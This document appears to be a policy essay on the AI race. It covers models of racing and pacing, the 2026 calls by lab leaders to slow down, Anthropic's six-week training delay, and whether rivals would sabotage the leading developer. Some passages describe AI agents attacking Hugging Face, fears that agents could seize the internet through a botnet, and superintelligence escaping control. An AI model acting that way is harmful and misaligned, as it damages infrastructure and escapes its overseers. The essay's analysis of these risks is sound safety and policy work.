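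But if the other country accelerates, a country should accelerate too, no matter how large *c* is. It incurs *c* either way, so *c* cancels out of the comparison, as the damage does in Tan's model. So there is no equivalent of Subversion, in which a leader pauses alone because the danger is so great.

The countries in Abraham and colleagues' example are identical, so it doesn't directly show what a leader would do. We can adapt it by giving the leader a 95% chance of being first if both countries make the same choice. The leader can then gain at most 5 percentage points by accelerating. That is worth 0.4, which is less than *c* at 1, so it has no reason to accelerate first. But if the follower can raise its chance from 5% to 20% by accelerating alone, a gain worth 1.2, it will accelerate, and the leader will then do the same to win back the 15 points.

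In a second version of the model, AGI may arrive in any of a series of rounds, and countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. If *c* is 1 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, two countries with fixed strategies can both stay with the baseline if careful development earns at least 0.07 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it must earn at least 0.6 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder as AGI gets closer, unless careful products are much more profitable.

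A threat to accelerate permanently after any violation helps sustain careful development. With that threat in place, if AGI is unlikely enough in each round, careful development only has to be more rewarding than mutual acceleration. The threat depends on detecting violations, so Abraham and colleagues recommend ways for countries to verify each other's promises. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could also create conditions for cooperation.

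In the repeated game, accelerating changes who is likely to reach AGI first but not how soon AGI arrives. The game therefore leaves out the main benefit of slowing down in Gan's model, which is extra time for safety research. Including that benefit would strengthen the case for mutual restraint. It would also give a leader more reason to slow down alone, if the follower couldn't use the extra time to overtake.

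### Spending part of a lead on safety

Some people who want the United States to stay ahead argue that a lead makes caution possible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects the greatest danger during an intelligence explosion, when the leader may need to stop for six months to check that its systems are safe, or move much of its computing power from capability research to alignment.

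Aschenbrenner describes using some of a lead for safety as "cashing in" part of it. A country two years ahead might spend six months on safety and still be 18 months ahead, but he thinks a country with a two-month lead would almost certainly race through the intelligence explosion without stopping. Amodei gave a similar example, with the same figures, in an interview with ChinaTalk. He thought export controls were probably the best way to create a two-year lead but warned that the plan might not work.

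The 2013 model supports the basic idea, since its leader becomes safer as its lead grows. The model by Roussel and colleagues supports it too. But a lead only lets a leader be cautious without falling behind, and the leader still has to want to be cautious. Aschenbrenner believes that being even a few months ahead could bring a decisive military advantage. If so, a leader would lose a great deal by giving up six months, and one that isn't sure how far behind its rival is may decide to keep the whole lead.

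In practice, nobody seems to have a two-year lead. Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee in April 2026 that China's best models were several months or more behind American ones. Raschka put the lag of the best Chinese open-weight model in December at about three months. A six-month delay could erase a lead of that size.

The usable lead may be even shorter than these figures, because they measure how long ago the leader passed the follower's current level. A follower advancing faster than the leader did, like lab B in the first section, would catch up with a paused leader in less time.

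Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, proposes different plans for different amounts of available time. With strong international cooperation, developers might have ten years for safety work. The US government alone might secure one to three years. A leading company acting by itself might have two to nine months, which it would spend on reducing misalignment before handing work over to AI, even if the result was "janky".

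A lead in computing power could be easier to use for safety than a lead in time. A leader with three times its rival's computing power can devote two-thirds of its own to safety and still match the rival's capability research. Anthropic argued in 2026 that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, partly because of American export controls. Extra computing power would not help if the safety work needed months of careful testing by people, or if a rival stole the resulting model.

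Aschenbrenner is pessimistic about a treaty in which both countries slow down. He points out that nuclear arms control in the 1980s left each side with thousands of weapons, so secretly building a few more would not have changed much. But a country that secretly broke an AI treaty might gain a decisive advantage within months. The result on hidden capabilities supports part of this argument, because a long enough delay in detection can make pacing impossible. However, it also suggests that both countries would keep to the treaty despite slow detection if they thought the danger was high enough, and that faster detection might be sufficient if they thought it was moderate.

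A country's lead in AI can be larger than its top lab's lead over domestic competitors. The United States may be several months ahead of China, but Anthropic was only narrowly ahead of OpenAI in November 2026. If Anthropic alone spent six months on safety, it would probably lose first place to another American company long before a Chinese one caught up. To use the national lead for safety work, the leading American labs would have to slow down together, or the government would have to make them.

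## What happened when leading labs tried to slow down

The second half of 2026 provided the best test so far of whether a leader can leave the AI race. Employees and chief executives of the leading American labs publicly asked for a slowdown, and on November 30 Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model.

### A request for the means to slow down

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress until nobody could understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

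They described a problem much like the prisoner's dilemma. They wrote that competition strongly discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask any lab to slow down.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that labs may need to coordinate. Such common knowledge could matter a lot if racing and pacing are both equilibria, since each lab's best choice then depends on what it expects the others to do. But signing required very little sacrifice, and labs in a prisoner's dilemma would also like everyone to slow down, so the signatures don't show whether labs would keep an agreement.

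### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for the industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also thought the attack on Hugging Face could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

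Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because labs couldn't have used the time well. Models then were too weak to show how a dangerous one might behave. He argued that with current models, an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

In Gan's calibration, safety knowledge grows at the same rate whatever models are available, so a lab does well to go slowly while its models are weak. If researchers learn much more from stronger models, some of that early time would be wasted, which would be a reason to delay later instead.

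The essay proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and assess how it trains its models.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
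- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The commitment doesn't slow Anthropic down by itself, but it could help rivals trust a later promise to slow down, provided the evaluators can share their findings with those rivals.

### Support from rivals

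*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals backed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that labs needed to pace frontier development, and Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed work. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

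Musk's support is weaker evidence than Altman's, because a developer that is behind can gain when the leaders slow down. Altman's company was close to the front and had more to lose from slowing down. But none of the three promised to delay a particular model.

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their own favor. This was a reasonable test because slowing down, unlike an endorsement, would require the labs to give something up.

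Trump rejected a slowdown. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes him as saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose name uses the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

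The accord has four layers. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they don't hack other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should then check the same thing. An independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

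The companies face no penalty for ignoring any part of the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described the accord as only "a start".

Gan finds that the accord doesn't slow the race in his model, because it sets no limit on speed. Each lab can still choose how much computing power to put into capability research, and still gains as much from getting ahead. If the audits led every lab to double the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 10%, racing labs would raise the share used for capability research from 50% to 59%. The chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 67.5%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 5%.

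Adding a voluntary promise about speed wouldn't help much either, because every lab would want to break it. At the pace set by the common rule, one more month of delay lowers the total hazard by far less than a racing lab would require to justify waiting.

However, the model leaves out how well the audits work. OpenAI was not running its monitoring system on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, and an auditor might have noticed this. So the accord could prevent some accidents even if every lab continues at full speed.

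Some evidence suggests that OpenAI needed such a check. Basu cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that the company's executives had dismissed their own staff's safety concerns months before the first attacks. On the same day, OpenAI announced a range of products that would make its AI more independent.

### Anthropic's delay

Two months later, Anthropic did, on a small scale, what Sacks had asked for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data.

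Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

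The company also took several other steps:

- It moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Existing models remain available.
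- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this as a first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this is a real sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public claim if it were false. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, who could settle the question if they can see the company's training plans and publish what they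 learn.

### Six weeks or three days

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

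The two figures measure different things. Anthropic is postponing one training run by six weeks while continuing its research. The run can use what the company learns in the meantime, so the resulting model may be better than one trained in November, and the company recovers much of the lost time.

The 14-day wait probably matters more if Anthropic keeps to it. Lifland estimates that using it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The delays probably add up because each wait interrupts the process in which one model helps build the next.

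Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland's estimates for that wait are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months. These are generous because Lifland assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, whereas Amodei proposed it only for models with significantly greater capabilities.

These estimates are uncertain and leave out some benefits of delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. But two or three days is very little extra time for safety research. At full speed in Gan's model, even a three-day delay by every lab would lower the total hazard by less than 0.01, from 1.39.

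Larger cuts to capability research by one lab would help more, but much less than the same cuts by all three labs. The table shows the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model if one lab, or all three, reduce the share of computing power they spend on this research. At full speed, the labs spend 50% of their computing power on it, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

| Reduced share | Rivals' share if one lab slows | Catastrophe if one lab slows | Catastrophe if all three slow |
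|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

One lab alone achieves 27% to 30% of the reduction that all three would achieve together, only slightly less than a one-third share. In this model, a careful lab's effort therefore still helps, but the lab bears the whole commercial cost while its rivals share the benefit.

### Whether pacing protects the firm in front

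In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei sincerely believes what he writes but objects that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. The company was already winning, and it wanted the government to require testing and auditing it had already adopted. Karpf also points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

The objection is partly right. If every lab slows down by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead and a rival is less likely to overtake it. But a leader is unlikely to agree to a slowdown on any other terms, so any agreement may have to preserve its lead.

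The details of a rule could also hurt the leader. Amodei wants governments to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The leader would reach such a threshold first, and followers could catch up while it waited. Rules about audits and evaluators are more likely to favor Anthropic, because it has already paid for some of these measures and small companies may find them harder to afford.

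### Whether companies can police themselves

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose large fines. He expects evaluators without that power to become dependent on the companies they inspect, as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen did with Enron before the energy company collapsed.

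Pay is one reason it is hard to keep evaluators independent. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn far less than the people they work beside will eventually apply for the same jobs, and if the AI industry pays them equally well, they aren't independent. He also quotes another critic's complaint that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

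In November, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how fast the company's research was accelerating, which is some evidence against this view. However, Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish.

Amodei thinks voluntary steps should lead to law. His November essay proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or by organizations they license, and Lifland supports giving the government power to block dangerous models. Lifland expects people to dispute the government's judgments, because nobody can yet measure the risks well, but prefers this to trusting companies to judge their own work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that companies should also remain liable for the harm they cause, but thinks liability alone would not give them strong enough incentives.

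### China's response

Amodei accepts that China limits how much democracies can slow down. He wrote in September that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake them. In November he estimated that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

TechRadar reports that the Chinese government called the proposal "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". The essay had described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world, and it combined an offer to coordinate on safety with continued limits on chip exports. Chinese officials would understandably suspect that its main purpose was to keep their country behind.

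Mowshowitz thinks the United States can take reasonable precautions because it is far enough ahead and has other ways to slow China down. He supports three bills that Amodei recommended for this purpose. Tighter export controls could give American labs more time, but they may also make it harder to persuade China to slow down alongside the United States.

Lifland doubts that any lead will be long enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the offer was serious. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research but go as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

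The White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small step that Amodei praised. A hotline doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, but it could make an accident easier to deal with.

### Antitrust law

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' support for slowing down was an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

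Publicly agreeing with an essay is a weaker commitment than agreeing to delay a product. The accord's regular meetings to set standards may also raise antitrust concerns, but Gan notes that its commitments cover safety controls, not speed. He adds that the Justice Department weighs the benefits and harms of some joint work on standards instead of banning it outright. His model supports treating limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but it doesn't prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

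Labs can discuss how to test a model with fairly little legal risk, and each can delay its own models without asking anyone. A private agreement between labs on speed would do more to slow the race but would be much harder to defend in court. A government limit would avoid most of that risk, because each company would be obeying the law rather than a deal with its rivals.

### Whether a delay gives the lead away

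A lab that slows down alone may simply let a less careful one win. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated this with rough numbers. In the example, Anthropic thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic wins the race and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping completely would then lower the overall chance to 60%.

A shorter delay can still be worthwhile. Suppose Anthropic has an even chance of being first, and the chance of a good outcome is 80% if it wins and 60% if a rival does, which makes the overall chance 70%. If a delay raised the chance of success with Anthropic's own AI to 90%, it would be worthwhile as long as Anthropic's chance of being first stayed above one in three. The case for staying in front therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's belief that its rivals are less careful, since it would lose nothing by letting equally careful rivals win.

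Amodei has another reason to stay ahead, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies often become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, although he admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field.

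Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade. Anthropic's progress pushes its rivals to go faster as well as to be safer, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low. Amodei concedes that a company can still influence others from second place. If so, losing first place for a few months would reduce his influence less than the argument about careless rivals implies.

### What slowing down has cost so far

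The longest known slowdown at a leading lab was OpenAI's after the Hugging Face attack, but the company was still a close second to Anthropic in November. Investors also remained interested after it decided not to sell shares in 2026. Basu cites a report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A leading lab can apparently lose some weeks of work and keep its position, though OpenAI kept releasing products throughout and Anthropic had problems of its own.

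Anthropic could afford a delay better than most companies. It had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and its shares had begun trading on November 19, according to Ortutay. It announced the delay 11 days later. A lab that still needed to persuade investors to fund its next model might have found it much harder to delay.

The training delay may also hurt Anthropic less than its other measures. Lifland's estimate of two to three days doesn't include the effects of moving 100 people away from capability research, which could slow the company for much longer than six weeks, or of pausing releases, which could lose it customers if a rival offers something better.

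By early December, it was too soon to know whether OpenAI or Google would delay a model in response, or whether customers would leave. January will be a better test, because Anthropic will have to decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to start training. That decision will be easy if Anthropic still leads, but if a rival has overtaken it and the security and alignment work isn't finished, it will have to choose between meeting its own standard and catching up.

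## Whether rivals would attack the leader

A rival that can't catch the leader or persuade it to slow down could try to damage the leader's AI project instead. Collapse from such an attack is the only one of the four kinds that would happen to a developer because it leads.

### The threat of sabotage

The best-known argument that a dominant lead invites attack comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. Superintelligence is AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. The paper argues that rivals couldn't trust the only state with superintelligence to leave them in peace, so they would try to sabotage that state's project before it was complete.

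Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, rivals make starting a project look pointless by threatening to wreck it before its owner can use it, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack.

The three deny advocating attacks. They expect states to threaten sabotage anyway and want to make those threats less likely to end in war. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain how this might work. States would begin with mild sabotage, tell each other what would provoke something worse, and gradually add inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors with no human involvement.

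The argument that rivals would attack the leader holds only if they can see the lead, believe it will be decisive, can disrupt it, and prefer the risk of war to losing the race.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, groups the premises differently and estimates how likely each is. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. He gives a 60% chance that, if so, Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25% for the whole sequence.

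Delaney's first two estimates imply a 42% chance of a six-month delay for the leader, whatever happens at the last step. That delay would count as a collapse because it is longer than the lead over the best Chinese models. But the estimates are one researcher's guesses, and nobody has a record of similar cases to check them against.

### Why the case for racing is also a case for attacking

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from what people who want the United States to race assume. These assumptions are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that states know this and put their own survival first. A rival with the same beliefs would see the American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centers or chip factories, and would have to do so before the project succeeded.

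Katzke and Futerman find problems with three ways to race without a serious risk of war. Rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then the United States would have no reason to race against them. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of that size would need too much electricity, equipment and staff to stay secret. Rivals might also choose not to attack because they expected to win the race, but that would require a very close race with no time to spare for safety.

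The third possibility puts a leader in a difficult position because, if Katzke and Futerman are right, the long lead that makes an accident less likely in the 2013 model also makes an attack more likely.

Better security has a similar drawback. Rivals who can steal the leader's research can keep up, so the leader gains little from racing, but if security stops them, they have more reason to use force. Strict security might also concentrate the work in a few places, which a single attack could destroy.

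The evidence that rivals would attack the leader is thin. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to very powerful AI, in which the states that fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict, but the players had no real cities at risk.

### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman also think a race could end in loss of control over the AI, or in a few people using it to take over their own country. With the risk of war added, even the winner might do worse than if nobody had raced. They therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoff table.

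The table compares it with the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. The numbers are payoffs to one state.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | It alone holds back | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Trust dilemma | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the trust dilemma, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing only if its rival races. (The published table has the 0 and the 2 the other way round, which contradicts the paper's explanation of the game.)

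With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is more than one in nine (11%). Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race. But the threshold is this low only because the payoff for holding back alone is barely worse than the payoff when both states race. A state that puts survival first would presumably consider holding back alone much worse, and giving that outcome a payoff of −10 would raise the threshold to 58%.

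Another of their examples shows why inspections might still work. Suppose the United States thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States doesn't. If the United States cares only about survival and considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. Inspections that cut China's chance to 5% would reverse that choice. So would a 15% chance that the American project would provoke a ruinous war, which is roughly how a threat of sabotage is supposed to deter a leader.

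The model by Abraham and colleagues allows for either game. Katzke and Futerman get a trust dilemma by assuming that racing is extremely dangerous even for the winner. If a government doesn't believe racing is that dangerous, calling the situation a trust dilemma won't change its choice.

### Shifting power as a cause of war

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, warns that a country that races could lose to its rival, trigger a war or lose control of its AI. War could start because automated weapons would leave governments less time to think in a crisis, or because uncertainty about what each side's AI can do might lead both to expect victory. Unlike these two causes, fear of a shift in power makes the leader a particular target, because a state that expects to be much weaker later may prefer to fight now.

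That fear concerns future power, so the target isn't always whoever is ahead today. In Thucydides' history of the Peloponnesian War, Sparta, the established power, fought because it feared the growth of Athens. If labs A and B from the first section were in rival countries, A's country might attack B's to stop B from taking the lead. The fastest developer would then be the target even though it was still behind.

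Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war over AI. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a project, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. They think war would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

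### Seeing the lead and drawing a line

AI capability is much harder to measure than a missile stockpile. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the case for MAIM underestimates how hard it is to observe a rival's progress. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR couldn't say for certain whether the company had crossed its own threshold for acceleration. A foreign intelligence agency would usually have less information.

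Even a rival that could see everything the leader was doing might not know when to attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch. A leader could advance in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. That is a fair point about deterrence in general, but a grid failure is obvious when it happens, while a lab might hand over its research to AI so gradually that nobody could say when human involvement ended.

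Rivals may also have too little time to act. *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies a key assumption, that rivals can detect dangerous progress and stop it in time. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Abecassis thinks an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, while they expect months or years.

Poor visibility could also endanger the leader, because a rival might overestimate the lead and attack too early. American analysts once made a similar overestimate when they credited the Soviet Union with missiles it didn't have. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that mutual threats of sabotage are stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it.

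### Whether a lead would overcome nuclear weapons

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would let one nuclear power conquer another. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that the leader would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or build a nearly perfect defense against them.

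A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. It would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, and the rival could use decoys to make it harder. Even a perfect missile defense wouldn't stop a state from smuggling bombs into the leader's cities. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

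If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that loses the AI race can still protect its most important interests, so it has much less reason to attack the leader. His argument is strongest if the lead grows slowly, since the countermeasures he describes take time to build. Rendall and colleagues add that a superintelligence might do things that people can't anticipate, which is possible but hard to plan for.

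A rival's decision to attack depends on what it believes, whether or not Fearon is right. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) discusses a RAND paper by Burdette and Demelash, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This is a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because officials who understand how powerful AI might become can prepare for it but also have more reason to attack a rival that is close to building it.

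Delaney reports that influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. This makes a Chinese attack less likely for now, but the risk could rise quickly if these people changed their minds, even if the American lead stayed the same.

### Whether sabotage would work

Hendrycks and Khoja think the leading projects are very vulnerable. Training the best models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Most labs also have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

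Wildeford and Delaney are less sure, because a lab could rebuild a damaged data center, move its training elsewhere or spread it over many sites, and a determined government might pay for fortified data centers. Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, expects sabotage to become harder as AI takes over more of the work and checks it for errors. He also doubts that a delay of a few months would achieve much.

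A delay of a few months might not prevent superintelligence, but it could easily let a rival overtake the leading developer. A state that only wanted to keep its own labs competitive could therefore succeed with a modest cyberattack, while one that feared conquest would have to attack repeatedly or do much more damage.

Protecting data centers could also make an eventual attack worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM might want labs to have less than the strongest possible cybersecurity. Few labs would welcome that advice, because the same weaknesses would make them easier to steal from.

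### The risk of war

An attack on an AI project could bring severe retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Most governments also regard training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data center as an act of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect such attitudes to change as governments realize what superintelligence could do. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. But Iran had no nuclear weapons and was far weaker than the United States, whereas an attack on the AI leader would probably involve a weaker state striking a nuclear-armed one. Mowshowitz observes that preventive attacks have been rare even when they would have made strategic sense, and that North Korea bet correctly that nobody would stop it from building a bomb.

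The threat might also fail to deter the leader. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses its AI project whether it gives in or is attacked, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat still forces the leader to spend on defenses and encourages it to choose less alarming methods. But if Rehman and colleagues are right, threats would do less to prevent attacks, because the leader would continue until a rival attacked.

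*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing these threats with mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller also favor resilience and want the United States to focus on avoiding a strategic disaster whether or not it wins the race.

### Theft as a safer alternative

A rival can also close the gap by stealing, with much less risk of war. In another chapter of the Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, mentions a reported hack of OpenAI in 2023 and the reported theft of trade secrets from Google by a Chinese national. In May 2025, Anthropic claimed to have protected itself against sophisticated attackers other than states.

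Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distillation, a milder example because it doesn't require taking a model's weights. The danger of theft was one reason for Anthropic's six-week delay, so it has already slowed a leader slightly.

These cases show that leading labs attract thieves, but not that the lab in first place attracts the most. They involve three companies near the frontier, and a thief may choose the one with the weakest security. None of the three collapsed. Theft may even protect the leader from more damaging attacks, since a rival that can copy its models has less need to destroy them.

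### The size of the lead and its speed

The danger of attack should rise with the size of the lead. In an invented example, a rival considers war and domination by the leader equally bad, and wants to minimize their combined chance. A missile strike on the leader's data centers would reduce the chance of domination to 10% but carry a 50% chance of war. Theft would carry only a 1% chance of war, but it would help less against a wide lead because the rival has too few chips to make full use of a stolen model. A strike could therefore become the rival's better option as the lead grows.

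| Rival's choice | Combined chance with a narrow lead | Combined chance with a wide lead |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40% | 90% |
| Steal the model | 25% + 1% = 26% | 80% + 1% = 81% |
| Missile strike | 10% + 50% = 60% | 10% + 50% = 60% |

The rival would steal from a leader that was slightly ahead and attack one that was far ahead. If it thought a strike would almost certainly cause a war, it would not attack in either case.

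Speed matters mostly because it changes the size of the lead. A three-month lead is 3 points for a leader that gains 1 point a month, but 15 points for one that gains 5. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, who defends MAIM, thinks a large gap opened this way would probably be enough to make a rival act.

Very fast progress might be safer for the leader in one respect, because a rival could notice it too late. Delaney thinks an attack is most plausible if the takeoff lasts months to years, because the United States might never gain a decisive lead in a slower takeoff and China might not have time to respond to a faster one.

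### Which developer an attack would hit

A cyberattack or theft can target a single lab, but sabotaging only the leading one would achieve little if another lab in the same country were almost as good. Because OpenAI was so close behind Anthropic in November 2026, China would have had to disrupt several companies to delay American AI by six months. The leading lab is therefore a more attractive target if it is far ahead of its domestic competitors, or if the government merges the country's labs into one national project.

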